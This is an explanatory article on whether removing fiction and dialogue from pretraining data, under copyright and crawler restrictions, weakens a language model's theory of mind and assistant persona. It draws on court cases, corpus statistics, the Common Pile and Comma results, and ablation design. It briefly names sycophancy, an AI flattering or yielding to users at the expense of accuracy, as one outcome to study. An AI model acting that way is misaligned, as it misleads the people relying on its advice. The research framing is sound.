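# How removing fiction and dialogue from pretraining data affects a language model's social reasoning and persona

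## Pretraining text, registers and the assistant persona

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on enormous amounts of text, and its abilities depend on what that text contains. Most of the text comes from the web, and the rest comes from books and other collections. Copyright rules and lawsuits are changing which text developers can use. They are especially likely to restrict fiction (invented narrative such as novels and short stories) and dialogue (text in which two or more speakers take turns). Both consist largely of people dealing with one another, so a model trained without them might understand people less well and have less to draw on when it has to behave like a particular character.

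### Predicting the next word

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is the unit of text a model reads, about three quarters of an English word. If the model gave probability p to the token that did come next, the penalty is −log p, which is close to zero when p is near 1 and about 4.6 (using natural logarithms) when p is 0.01. The training procedure adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

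Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, trace next-word prediction to Claude Shannon's 1948 work on communication, when prediction meant counting. To guess what follows "Call" in "Call me Ishmael", one counts how often "me" comes next in a collection of writing. Counting fails on word sequences that the collection lacks, and for decades the standard models used only the previous two words. Neural networks can generalise to new sequences and use very long stretches of earlier text. The longer context matters for social reasoning because the two words before the one being predicted rarely show what a character believes.

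*The LAMBADA dataset* (Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2016) presents some ten thousand passages whose last word people could guess from the whole passage but not from the final sentence alone. In one, from an unpublished novel, a woman tells a man that she had thought she was going to lose the baby. He says he was scared too. She is surprised, and when he asks why, she says the baby wasn't exactly planned. He replies, "Do you honestly think that I would want you to have a", with the last word left out.

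The missing word is "miscarriage". "Dog" or "drink" would also be grammatical, and "baby" would fit both the grammar and the topic but reverse the man's meaning. A reader who finds the right word has probably worked out that she suspects he would have been relieved, that he has noticed the suspicion, and that he is rejecting it.

A model that correctly guesses "miscarriage" is probably keeping track of what the characters believe, but it may not be. "Lose the baby" nearly means "miscarriage", and Paperno and colleagues classify the item as one that a near-synonym makes easier. In more than 80% of their passages, the answer also appears earlier in the text. A correct guess on one passage is therefore weak evidence that a model tracks anybody's beliefs. Over millions of such passages, however, a model that represents who believes what should have a lower total loss than one that does not, so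 training pushes towards such representations. Only experiments can show how strong that push is and whether simpler strategies get most of the benefit.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give a case where the shortcut is less obvious. In a story completed by one of Anthropic's models, Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior job. She does not know that he has been pursuing the same job for months, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue the story sensibly, a model has to track Linda's and David's understanding of the situation separately. They make the same argument about a web forum, where predicting the next post means simulating its writer's goals, temperament and style.

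### From base model to assistant

A base model is a model that has only been pretrained. It continues documents, so when given a question about a leaking boiler, it may answer, or it may write a post from a second forum user whose boiler also leaks. Developers can get a rough assistant out of it by formatting the input as a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant and letting the model write the assistant's part. The model is still only predicting text, but a helpful reply is now the most probable continuation. Marks and colleagues describe an early version of this method, from 2021, that put fourteen sample conversations before the user's request.

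Post-training makes the arrangement permanent and produces the kind of system most users know. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers. Further training then strengthens the responses that people prefer or that earn a reward, and weakens the rest.

A persona, in the basic sense, is a character or stable set of dispositions that a model can adopt in what it writes. Examples include Barack Obama giving a speech, Linda, and the helpful assistant. Under the persona selection model proposed by Marks and colleagues, post-training mostly selects and refines a character from those learned in pretraining. Whether or not that account is right, each of an assistant's answers is a turn in a conversation, so text that shows how people converse and how a character stays recognisable from one page to the next seems obviously useful for training an assistant.

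### Register, fiction and dialogue

Linguists sort text by register, a variety of language tied to a situation, such as a news report, a research article or a chat between friends. The situation shapes the wording. For example, friends in conversation use contractions and refer to things as "this" and "that" because they share a setting and speak quickly. Computer scientists more often use the word "genre", and the difference hardly matters for sorting web pages.

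Fiction is hard to place in this scheme because the author invents the situation that shapes its wording. Egbert and Mahlberg (2020), in *Fiction—One Register or Two?*, argue that a novel also contains more than one situation. They split 44 nineteenth-century novels, 15 of them by Dickens, into the words inside quotation marks and the words outside. Quoted speech made up 36% of the 8.3 million words. It resembled face-to-face conversation, while the narration was more like informational prose. Earlier work that they cite, by Douglas Biber and Edward Finegan, had found that dialogue in novels relies more on second-person pronouns, contractions and "private verbs", which name states that nobody else can observe, such as thinking or knowing. However, Egbert and Mahlberg also quote the critic Norman Page, who thought it overwhelmingly likely that no novel's dialogue is mainly an accurate record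 of spontaneous talk. The proportions of speech and narration in these novels may also differ from those in recent fiction, such as thrillers.

Fiction and dialogue overlap. Novels contain a great deal of dialogue, and film scripts are fiction made almost entirely of it. Forum threads are also dialogue, but much of what people post there is true stories about people in their lives. No single deletion separates these kinds of text cleanly, and the labels available for web text can make separating them harder.

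The most widely used scheme comes from the Corpus of Online Registers of English, or CORE, a hand-labelled sample of nearly 50,000 web documents. Laippala, Rönnqvist and colleagues (2022) set out its eight main registers and 47 subregisters in *Register identification from the unrestricted open Web*. The main register called "Narrative" includes short stories, news reports, sports reports, travel blogs, personal blogs and historical articles. CORE contains 272 short stories and 10,399 news reports and news blogs. *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* (2025) illustrates Narrative with a line about an advocacy group's list of questions on ferry services in British Columbia. Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) found in *Register Always Matters* that the register of pretraining text changes a model's test scores. They describe Narrative only as "News, blogs".

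*An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies* (Burchell, de Gibert et al., 2025) applied an automatic classifier with almost the same labels to a very large collection of English web pages. The classifier labeled 18.1% as Narrative, 6.5% as Interactive Discussion (mostly forums) and 0.2% as Spoken. Deleting "Narrative" to remove fiction would discard nearly a fifth of the collection, and most of the deleted text would be journalism and blogging.

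A second scheme, WebOrganizer, comes closer to isolating fiction and dialogue. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted a cleaned web collection of 200 billion tokens into 24 formats. "Creative Writing", which covers short stories, chapters of novels, poems and song lyrics, accounts for 1.9%. Comment sections and discussion forums make up 8.3%, question-and-answer forums 0.8%, and transcripts of spoken language 2.5%, though the transcripts include lectures and speeches, which have only one speaker. Personal blogs make up 22.9%. WebOrganizer also sorts pages by topic, but its "Literature" label can mislead because it covers criticism, linguistics and philosophy, while an extract from a novel about a first date goes under "Social Life".

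| Text | Invented? | Speakers take turns? | Main register in CORE | Format in WebOrganizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short story | Yes | In the characters' speech | Narrative | Creative Writing |
| Film script or transcript | Usually | Yes | Spoken | Audio Transcript |
| Song lyrics | Sometimes | Rarely | Lyrical | Creative Writing |
| Forum thread | Rarely | Yes | Interactive Discussion | Comment Section |
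| Newspaper interview | No | Yes | Spoken | Audio Transcript |
| Personal blog | No | Rarely | Narrative | Personal Blog |
| News report | No | Only in quotations | Narrative | News Article |

In *Untangling the Unrestricted Web*, Henriksson, Myntti and colleagues (2024) note that hybrids, which combine features of several registers, may make up as much as a quarter of web documents. They attribute the performance ceiling they found in every classifier they tried more to the blurred boundaries between registers than to any weakness in the software.

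### The hypothesis and its rival

The case for expecting damage goes in steps:

1. Fiction and dialogue are dense in beliefs, motives and turn-taking, more so than most other text.
2. A model that has to predict such text gets a lower penalty if it can track who knows what, who wants what and how a given character talks. Pretraining on it therefore builds social skill and a stock of characters.
3. Post-training draws on that skill and that stock when it shapes the assistant.
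4. Removing the texts therefore weakens both, and the weakness shows in the finished assistant.

The first step has some linguistic evidence behind it, but Egbert and Mahlberg mainly measured the contrast between speech and narration within novels, which does not show that a novel is better than a personal blog. The second step has rested mostly on belief. Roland and So report that people who build models commonly believe the language of fiction is rich enough to cover all kinds of social life, and that this belief has gone mostly unexamined. They take it seriously because a novelist must create characters from nothing on the page, whereas a newspaper can mention a prime minister and rely on readers to know the rest.

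The argument is weakest between its second and fourth steps. A model can learn something from novels without needing novels to learn it. This gap leaves room for the rival hypothesis, which takes two forms.

Fiction is partly redundant as a source of social reasoning, because people explain each other's motives in nearly every kind of writing. Bloggers recount quarrels, reporters describe what officials knew and when, and biographers explain why their subjects acted as they did. Personal blogs made up more than a fifth of the web text that Wettig and colleagues sorted, and creative writing less than a fiftieth, so removing every short story would still leave many accounts of misunderstandings. These percentages understate fiction's share of training data, though, because developers have often added whole books from outside the web crawl. Roland and So cite the journalist Alex Reisner, who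 found that about a third of roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA were fiction.

The other form is that post-training can supply whatever pretraining left out. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for correct answers, can reliably bring out theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel. This works only if the training questions can't be answered by a shortcut, and several popular question sets fail that condition. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion for small models trained in the same general way. Even the favourable result doesn't show that post-training can replace the missing text, because the models had already been through ordinary pretraining and the rewards may have drawn out a skill learned from novels and forums.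 Showing that would require running the post-training on a model that never saw such text.

The three possibilities predict different things. If the original hypothesis is right, a base model trained without fiction and dialogue should do worse than an otherwise identical model trained with them, and the gap should survive post-training. If fiction and dialogue are redundant, the base models should differ little, provided the replacement text has enough people in it. If post-training is what matters, the base models should differ but the finished assistants should not. A mixture is likely, and the answer may well vary with the ability tested.

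Removing fiction and dialogue could affect four outcomes. The most direct is theory of mind, which is hardest in cases like Linda's, where somebody's belief is false. Moral judgement is the ability to tell right from wrong in a described situation, which often depends on what a person intended. Persona consistency means keeping the same character through a long conversation, even when the user pushes against it. Sycophancy is agreeing with, flattering or giving way to the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Even the direction of the effect on sycophancy is uncertain, because novels and forums contain many examples of flattery and about as many of people telling each other they are wrong.

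No known experiment removes both fiction and dialogue from pretraining and then measures all four outcomes. Researchers have trained models on one register at a time, compared models trained with and without novels, taught models theory of mind after pretraining, and looked for traces of characters inside trained models. Each of these studies is relevant to part of the argument, and the rest is inference.

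## What copyright removes from training data and what it leaves

Copyright law has not yet forced developers to train without fiction. The main American rulings on books have allowed companies to train on them but penalised companies for downloading them from pirate sites. Text is still becoming harder to get, because websites and forums are blocking the programs that collect their pages. Some developers also choose to use only text whose owners clearly permit reuse, which excludes nearly all fiction published since the 1920s and most everyday conversation. Of the models that exist, theirs are the closest to one trained without fiction and dialogue, but still not very close.

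### Court cases in the United States

The American cases depend on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors, and the two that matter most here are whether the copying serves a new purpose (lawyers call this "transformative" use) and whether it damages the market for the original work.

The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a chatbot on copyrighted books was lawful, as was buying and scanning printed books, but that downloading millions of books from pirate sites to build a permanent library was not. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, and a judge approved the settlement in July 2026. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. Anthropic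 must also destroy the pirated files, according to Twin Cities News Talk's *Court Approves Record $1.5B Copyright Settlement* (2026).

Bartz v. Anthropic concerned published books, including novels, but its outcome restricts only how a company gets its copies. If buying and scanning a book cost $20 (an illustrative figure), the same 482,000 books would have cost under $10 million. The settlement therefore gives a large company good reason to stop pirating novels but little reason to stop using them. A university might not have $10 million, and it couldn't safely publish the scans, which matters to researchers who want others to inspect and reuse their training data.

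Judge Vince Chhabria also sided with the developer on training in Kadrey v. Meta, two days after Alsup's decision. He found Meta's use of 13 authors' books highly transformative, so the authors could win only with strong evidence of market harm. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) notes that the record contained none. The ruling is therefore narrower than it looks, because other authors might bring evidence that machine-written books are reducing sales of human-written ones. Novelists seem well placed to do so, since a model can write a romance that competes with other romances, while it's much harder to see how a model would compete with a transcript of a parliamentary debate.

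The authors have asked for permission to appeal, Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports. The rest of their case concerns BitTorrent, a file-sharing system whose users normally upload to one another while they download. *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense* (Van der Sar) describes the dispute over whether Meta unlawfully distributed pirated books this way. Several publishers have brought related suits, which also concern acquiring and sharing copies. Their catalogues range from textbooks to the true personal stories of the Chicken Soup for the Soul series. Judge Chhabria will hear motions in February 2027 and has set the first trial for May 3, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026).

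A case in New York could go further. In April 2025 the federal courts combined a dozen suits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including one by the Authors Guild and one by The New York Times. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein in September 2026 to decide the fair-use question without a trial. In November he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups, and by mid-month he had not ruled.

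The authors' claims cover novels and non-fiction, and the newspapers' claims cover journalism. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the news plaintiffs alone assert rights in 10.8 million works. A ruling against OpenAI could restrict training itself, regardless of how the company got its copies. The US government supports OpenAI, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. The Wikimedia Foundation, which backs neither party, took a position that would leave pretraining unrestricted. By Rijo's summary, it believes that training was probably fair use but that ChatGPT's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not.

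### Memorisation, opt-outs and disclosure in Europe

In the European Union, a 2019 directive lets anyone with lawful access to a text copy it for "text and data mining", meaning automated analysis, unless the owner has reserved that right. Owners of online text can do this with a machine-readable notice. The rule covers all kinds of text, so novels and forum posts are available for training unless their owners opt out.

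In November 2025 the Munich regional court found a limit to this exception. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple requests. The court treated the lyrics stored in the model's parameters as copies. It held that the exception covers copying a text to analyse it, but not a copy that remains in the finished model. OpenAI could still appeal.

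The same court took a similar view of recorded music in 2026, when GEMA sued the music generator Suno. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores a work imperfectly but well enough to recover it. They also found that Suno had accessed the songs unlawfully by getting around YouTube's download restrictions. A British court had earlier rejected the idea that a model contains copies of its training data.

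GEMA v. OpenAI is about song lyrics, but its reasoning also applies to poems and to any passage of a novel that a model can reproduce from memory. The ruling does not forbid training on such works if the model doesn't memorise them. Models mostly memorise text that recurs many times in the training data, so they are much more likely to memorise a famous lyric than a novel that appears once. A developer might respond by removing duplicates more thoroughly, and would lose very little fiction by doing so.

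The EU's AI Act also places duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. Since August 2025, providers of new models have had to adopt a policy for respecting opt-outs and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's template for the summary includes the names of major datasets, the most heavily scraped web domains, and a general description of the kinds of text used, but not the share of each kind. The disclosures may help an author find out whether a company scraped a particular site, but they won't show how much fiction a model was trained on. The disclosure requirement also doesn't forbid the use of any text.

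### Forums that restrict access

Dialogue is disappearing from training data because the companies that run forums decide who can collect posts in bulk. Forum users usually own the copyright in their posts, but they rarely sue.

A site can ask crawlers (the programs that gather web pages) to stay away by listing them in a public file called robots.txt. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) points to a sharp rise in mid-2023 in the number of sites blocking AI crawlers, as site owners learned how their text was being used. The file is only a request, though in Europe it can serve as a legal opt-out. Some platforms use stronger measures. Reddit began charging for bulk access in 2023 and has since sold access to AI developers.

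Openly licensed data can still become harder to obtain, as happened with StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Its users' posts are licensed for anyone to reuse, and for years the company uploaded complete copies to the Internet Archive, but it stopped in July 2024. A logged-in user can still download the data for a single site, but Kandpal and colleagues found that these files lacked many questions that were in earlier copies, and that files for closed sites were unavailable. They had to combine the last official copies with copies uploaded by volunteers.

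Blocking crawlers stops future collection but does not delete the text they have already gathered. A developer can still use old crawls containing forum arguments from 2015, unless it chooses to apply current opt-outs to older text. At first, conversational data will probably become outdated, and companies that can pay for it will probably have more of it than everyone else.

### What the Common Pile contains

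To find out how good a model could be without any disputed text, Kandpal and colleagues built the Common Pile, an eight-terabyte corpus of public-domain text and text whose owners openly license it for free reuse. They accepted Creative Commons licences that require only credit or sharing on the same terms, and rejected those that forbid commercial use or adaptation. This rule excludes some fiction that anyone can read for free, such as novels that Cory Doctorow has given away online under non-commercial licences.

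They also tried to avoid "license laundering", in which someone reposts a copyrighted work under a licence they have no right to grant. This meant they lost some dialogue, because they left out a dataset of discussions from Hacker News, a technology forum, and wikis that seemed to be collections of song lyrics or transcripts.

They then filtered the corpus and mixed it into a training set for two models called Comma. The table groups the 30 sources by their share of the tokens in that mix. The published shares add up to slightly more than 100%.

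| Kind of text | Sources | Share of training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | peS2o, PubMed, arXiv papers, arXiv abstracts | 34.4% |
| Online discussion | StackExchange, GitHub threads, Ubuntu chat logs | 20.3% |
| Code | The Stack v2, Python design documents | 13.0% |
| Wikis | Wikimedia sites, other wikis | 10.0% |
| Web pages | Openly licensed web crawl, news sites, Foodista (recipes), Public Domain Review | 8.8% |
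| Government and law | Patents, court cases, US regulations, US government publications | 7.1% |
| Textbooks and academic books | Directory of Open Access Books, LibreTexts, PressBooks, OERCommons | 2.4% |
| Public-domain books | Pre-1929 Books, Project Gutenberg, Library of Congress, Biodiversity Heritage Library | 2.1% |
| Parliamentary debate | UK Hansard | 1.4% |
| Practice tasks | Data Provenance Initiative | 0.5% |
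| Video transcripts | Openly licensed YouTube channels | 0.5% |

Almost all the fiction must be in the four collections of public-domain books. One of them, the Biodiversity Heritage Library, holds works of natural history, and excluding it lowers the maximum share of fiction to 1.9%. The other three mix novels with sermons, histories, travel books and much else. If half of Project Gutenberg and a fifth of the other two collections were fiction (both guesses), fiction would make up about 0.5% of the training tokens. There may be a little more in Wikisource, a Wikimedia site, and in openly licensed stories on the web.

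Half a percent of a trillion tokens is five billion tokens, or nearly 40,000 novels of 100,000 words each. That proportion is not vastly smaller than usual. Books made up 4.5% of LLaMA's training mix, according to Meta's 2023 paper on the model. If a third of them were fiction, as Reisner found for the largest of Meta's book collections, novels supplied about 1.5% of the mix, and the web text would have added some more fiction.

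The fiction differs more in age than in amount. Under American law, books published before 1929 had entered the public domain when Kandpal and colleagues assembled the corpus, and the cutoff moves forward a year each January. Comma could learn from Jane Austen how one character misjudges another, but it could learn very little from novels about how people speak now or about misunderstandings that involve text messages.

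Copyright also explains only part of the shortage. After filtering, the four book collections made up about 7.5% of the available text. Their share of the training mix fell to 2.1% because the researchers used favoured sources, such as research papers and StackExchange, six times. They used Project Gutenberg and the Pre-1929 Books once, and only a quarter of the other two collections. Six passes through Project Gutenberg would have raised it from 0.5% of the mix to about 3%. The researchers set the weights partly by training a small model on each large source and testing it on standard tests, mostly of general knowledge and common sense. Training ended with a "cool-down" on 38 billion tokens of text that they considered especially good, which included none of the four book collections.

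The figures for dialogue are more surprising. StackExchange, GitHub, the Ubuntu logs, Hansard and the video transcripts together supply 22% of the tokens. In the ordinary web text that Wettig and colleagues sorted, forums, comment sections, question-and-answer pages and transcripts came to less than 12%. Strict licensing nearly doubled the share of text in which people might take turns. What it changed was the subject of conversation:

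- StackExchange accounts for 13.5% of the tokens, and a large part of it is about programming. It does have sites on parenting, the workplace and interpersonal skills. Each document puts the accepted answer first and sorts the others by votes, so the order on the page may not be the order in which people wrote.
- GitHub threads, at 6.1%, are discussions of bugs and proposed changes to software.
- The Ubuntu logs, at 0.8%, come from chat channels for a computer operating system. Each document holds one channel's messages for one day, often with several conversations going on at once.
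- Hansard, at 1.4%, records speeches and questions in the UK's parliaments. The speakers accuse, evade and persuade one another, but in a formal setting with elaborate rules.
- The YouTube transcripts, at 0.5%, include lectures, tutorials, reviews and video diaries, many of which have only one speaker.

No source consists mainly of friends, relatives or colleagues talking about their lives. If a twentieth of StackExchange were about personal matters (another guess) and all of the YouTube transcripts counted as everyday speech, such conversation would total just over 1%. People who argue about a software bug still have to work out what the other person knows and has misunderstood, but jealousy, embarrassment and white lies presumably come up less often.

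### Other ways of drawing the line

KL3M, another English-language corpus, has a stricter rule. It rejects licences that require people to share adaptations on the same terms. Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues (2025) point out in *The German Commons* that this excludes Wikipedia. It also excludes StackExchange, which uses the same kind of licence. According to Kandpal and colleagues, the remaining text is almost entirely government documents. A model trained only on KL3M would see almost no fiction and little informal talk, though government records include some hearings and testimony.

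Common Corpus is about as large as the Common Pile but covers many more languages. Its licensing rules are similar, but it does not keep complete licence information for every document. When Gienapp and colleagues applied tighter licensing and quality standards to the German part of Common Corpus, the usable text fell from 112 billion tokens to 70 billion.

The German Commons, a corpus of 155 billion tokens, has almost the opposite balance to the Common Pile. News makes up 47% of it, nearly all from historical newspapers, and one collection of public-domain literature from Common Corpus makes up another 32%. The "literature" label may well cover non-fiction books too. Online discussion contributes less than 1%, mainly from Wikipedia's talk pages and the comment section of an Austrian newspaper. A corpus built under an open-licence rule can therefore contain very few old books or a great many,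 depending on what libraries have digitised and how the developers mix the sources.

Swiss universities released Apertus, a family of models, in 2025. Its developers trained it on public web text without requiring an open licence, but they honoured opt-outs in robots.txt, even for pages that crawlers had collected before the owner opted out. A personal blog, a short story on an amateur writer's site or a small forum about divorce could therefore stay in unless the site's owner had objected. Comma's training data, by contrast, excludes everything without explicit permission. The Apertus policy is closer to what European law requires, and it should remove far less of the web's fiction and everyday conversation.

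### How the Comma models perform

Kandpal and colleagues trained two seven-billion-parameter models, one on a trillion tokens of the mix and the other on two trillion tokens from two passes through it. They compared each model with others of the same size trained on about as much text, most of it unlicensed, including LLaMA at one trillion tokens and Llama 2 at two trillion. Scores are percentages. "Others" gives the lowest and highest scores among the five comparison models at one trillion tokens and the three at two trillion.

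| Test | Subject | Comma, 1 trillion | Others | Comma, 2 trillion | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 52.8 | 42.8–50.8 | 45.8 | 45.2–49.5 |
| ARC-Easy | Easier school science | 68.4 | 65.4–70.5 | 71.8 | 67.5–69.5 |
| MMLU | Academic and professional knowledge | 42.4 | 27.8–45.2 | 49.8 | 28.2–48.5 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no reading questions | 75.7 | 68.6–75.4 | 78.6 | 71.7–80.2 |
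| OpenBookQA | Applying science facts | 47.0 | 48.2–51.2 | 46.2 | 48.0–52.0 |
| HellaSwag | What happens next in an everyday activity | 62.6 | 70.3–77.6 | 64.4 | 73.4–76.2 |
| PIQA | How to do physical tasks | 70.8 | 76.0–78.0 | 72.5 | 76.7–77.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | General common sense | 59.4 | 57.2–63.3 | 64.0 | 61.8–66.6 |
| SocialIQA | Motives, feelings and reactions | 50.8 | 46.9–50.3 | 52.3 | 48.5–51.6 |
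| HumanEval | Writing code | 36.5 | 11.1–27.6 | 44.2 | 18.2–43.1 |
| MBPP | Writing code | 35.5 | 15.9–33.9 | 41.5 | 27.5–43.8 |

Comma does well on code and most of the knowledge tests, as expected given the research papers and software in its training data. Its average score is slightly higher than that of every comparison model at one trillion tokens and ranks second of four at two trillion.

The commonsense results are mixed. On HellaSwag, Comma trails the weakest comparison model by about eight points at one trillion tokens and nine at two trillion. On PIQA it trails by four or five points, but on CommonsenseQA it ranks near the middle of the comparison models.

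Missing web pages explain the gaps on HellaSwag and PIQA at least as well as missing novels do. HellaSwag's short descriptions of events, which a model has to continue, come from video captions and how-to articles, and PIQA's questions are about household tasks such as separating an egg yolk. Kandpal and colleagues cite Wettig and colleagues' finding that HellaSwag scores depend most on text such as personal blogs, tutorials, and pages about hobbies and sport. The Common Pile has little of any of these.

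The result is the opposite on the social test, SocialIQA, which describes a situation and offers three answers to a question about it. In one item, Jordan leans towards Tracy to tell her a secret, and the model has to choose the reason, which is to make sure that nobody else can hear. Comma has the highest score in both groups, although it was trained on very little modern fiction or everyday conversation.

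This is weak evidence against the strongest version of the original hypothesis, that a model trained without modern fiction should be visibly worse at reading people. Comma leads by 0.5 points in one group and 0.7 in the other, and with about 2,000 questions, chance alone can easily move a score by a point. SocialIQA also barely separates good models from bad ones at this size. For reference, Kandpal and colleagues included Qwen3 8B, a slightly larger model trained on 36 trillion tokens. It scored 77.0 on MMLU, where the one-trillion-token models ranged from 27.8 to 45.2, but only 55.0 on SocialIQA, where people score in the mid-80s and random guessing gets 33. That is only about five points higher than the models with one thirty-sixth of the training, so SocialIQA might not detect the effect of removing some novels.

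The questions are also easier than they sound. Neither Jordan nor Tracy has a false belief, and a model could pick the right answer just by associating secrets with not being overheard. None of the tests resembles the story of Linda and David, in which a model has to track separately what each person knows. The tests also don't measure moral judgement, sycophancy or whether a model can stay in character.

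### Why the comparison cannot isolate fiction

Even with better tests, the comparison would not show what fiction contributes, because Comma differs from the other models in many other ways. General web crawls supplied 82% of LLaMA's training text, according to Meta's paper, but under 9% of Comma's. StackExchange supplied 2% of LLaMA's text and 13.5% of Comma's. Comma also has its own tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) and its own training schedule, which repeated many of its sources six times or more. Losing modern novels could have lowered Comma's SocialIQA score by three points while the additional question-and-answer text raised it by three, and the table would not reveal either effect.

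The practice tasks are another complication because they may have given Comma some relevant practice that its rivals lacked. They include material from ATOMIC, a collection of everyday inferences about people's intentions and reactions, and SocialIQA based its questions on ATOMIC. They also include CoS-E, a set of explanations for answers to CommonsenseQA questions.

Kandpal and colleagues tested the effect of the practice tasks in smaller experiments that are much fairer than the main comparison. They trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models, each on 28 billion tokens from a different corpus, and one more on the Comma mix without the practice tasks. Removing the tasks lowered the HellaSwag score from 39.9 to 37.6 and left SocialIQA practically unchanged (39.4 with them, 39.8 without). This is reassuring only for small models, and the full-sized models were trained on a higher concentration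 of the tasks during the cool-down.

In the same experiments, HellaSwag scores for the other corpora range from 29.9 for KL3M to 48.2 for FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of ordinary web text. SocialIQA scores range only from 37.7 for Common Corpus to 40.3 for FineWeb, and KL3M, with its government documents, scores 38.0. All the SocialIQA scores are within seven points of random guessing, which is too low to reveal what the models lack, so the small gap between KL3M and FineWeb is weak evidence that government documents teach social reasoning almost as well as the whole web does.

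To test whether the order of the text mattered, the researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model in three stages, with most of the public-domain books in the first. By a calculation from their published mixtures, those books made up about 9% of this model's training text, compared with 2% in a run of the same length that used the standard mix throughout. The model with more books scored 48.6 on SocialIQA and the other scored 50.5, so the extra old books evidently didn't produce a large improvement. However, patents also rose from about 4% of the text to about 24%, all the extra books came early in training, and nobody knows how many of them were novels.

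The run without practice tasks removes one ingredient, retrains the model and compares the scores, which is the right design. A similar run without the book collections would test the value of old fiction far more directly than any comparison with LLaMA, and one without the forums and chat logs would do the same for dialogue. Kandpal and colleagues published neither. Norwegian researchers have compared models trained with and without copyrighted material, but the question is still open for the Common Pile. The two missing runs would measure only the value of pre-1929 books and technical discussion, which are the fiction and dialogue that copyright does not remove.

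## How to set up a removal experiment

Both missing runs would be ablations, as experiments of this design are usually called. For a first attempt at removing fiction, a researcher could train models of 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, the scale Myntti and colleagues used to compare registers. If 2% of that text is fiction, the researcher has to find and replace two billion tokens, or about 15,000 novels' worth. How they find the fiction, what they replace it with and how they test the models can each affect the result.

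### Labelling the text

Nobody can sort 100 billion tokens by hand, so a classifier has to do it. Myntti and colleagues used one based on a later version of the CORE scheme, with nine main registers (machine translation is the new one) and 25 subregisters. Their multi-label classifier gives each page a separate score from 0 to 1 for every register. The page receives every label whose score reaches a threshold, which is 0.4 for English. A post about how the writer learned to bake might score 0.7 for Narrative and 0.5 for How-to-Instructions and receive both labels. A page that scores under 0.4 for every register receives no label.

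A classifier threshold that works for general labelling may not suit removal. Lowering it leaves less fiction in the data but also removes more of the other text. The researcher also has to decide how to handle mixed documents, such as a writing tutorial that includes a complete short story.

Register labels can't isolate fiction because Narrative is mostly journalism and blogging, so the experiment needs a purpose-built classifier. The method behind WebOrganizer would work. Wettig and colleagues defined their categories in ordinary English, had a very large model label 80,000 pages, and trained a much smaller model to reproduce the labels. A researcher could do the same with a single question, whether a page tells an invented story. However, the small model would reproduce the large one's mistakes. Wettig and colleagues merged comment sections with discussion forums because the large model's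 labels for them were uncertain, and a first-person short story can be even harder to tell from a memoir.

Fiction is also rare, which makes even an accurate classifier disappointing. Take a million documents, 2% of them fiction, and a classifier that is right 98% of the time both about fiction and about everything else:

| | Flagged as fiction | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction (20,000) | 19,600 | 400 |
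| Not fiction (980,000) | 19,600 | 960,400 |

Half of what the classifier removes is not fiction. In general, if fiction makes up a share p of the documents, and the classifier correctly recognises a share s of the fiction and a share c of the rest, the fraction of flagged documents that really are fiction is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)(1 − c)).

To raise the share of removed text that is fiction from 50% to 90% without missing more fiction, the classifier would have to correctly identify 99.8% of the non-fiction. Raising the classifier's threshold brings it closer to that figure but leaves more fiction in the training data.

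A careless filter would remove some memoirs, personal blogs and true crime along with the novels, because these are the nonfiction documents that look most like fiction. They are full of people and their motives, and according to the rival hypothesis they make fiction redundant. Removing them would therefore make the novels seem more important than they are.

Reading a few hundred flagged documents gives a decent estimate of how many are really fiction. Finding the fiction that the classifier missed is harder. In the example, only about one kept document in 2,400 is fiction, so a random sample of a few hundred would probably contain none. The researcher should instead sample mainly from documents that scored just under the threshold. For whole books, a library catalogue is probably a better guide than any classifier.

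Cleaning the data can change how much fiction it contains before anyone labels the documents. Developers often use quality filters, which score pages and keep the best. Wettig and colleagues found that these filters also change the mix of topics and formats. One popular filter scores pages on educational value, and another scores them on resemblance to a reference collection made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations. To avoid such shifts, Myntti and colleagues chose a less thoroughly cleaned version of their web collection, although it produces slightly worse models.

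### Checking for leakage

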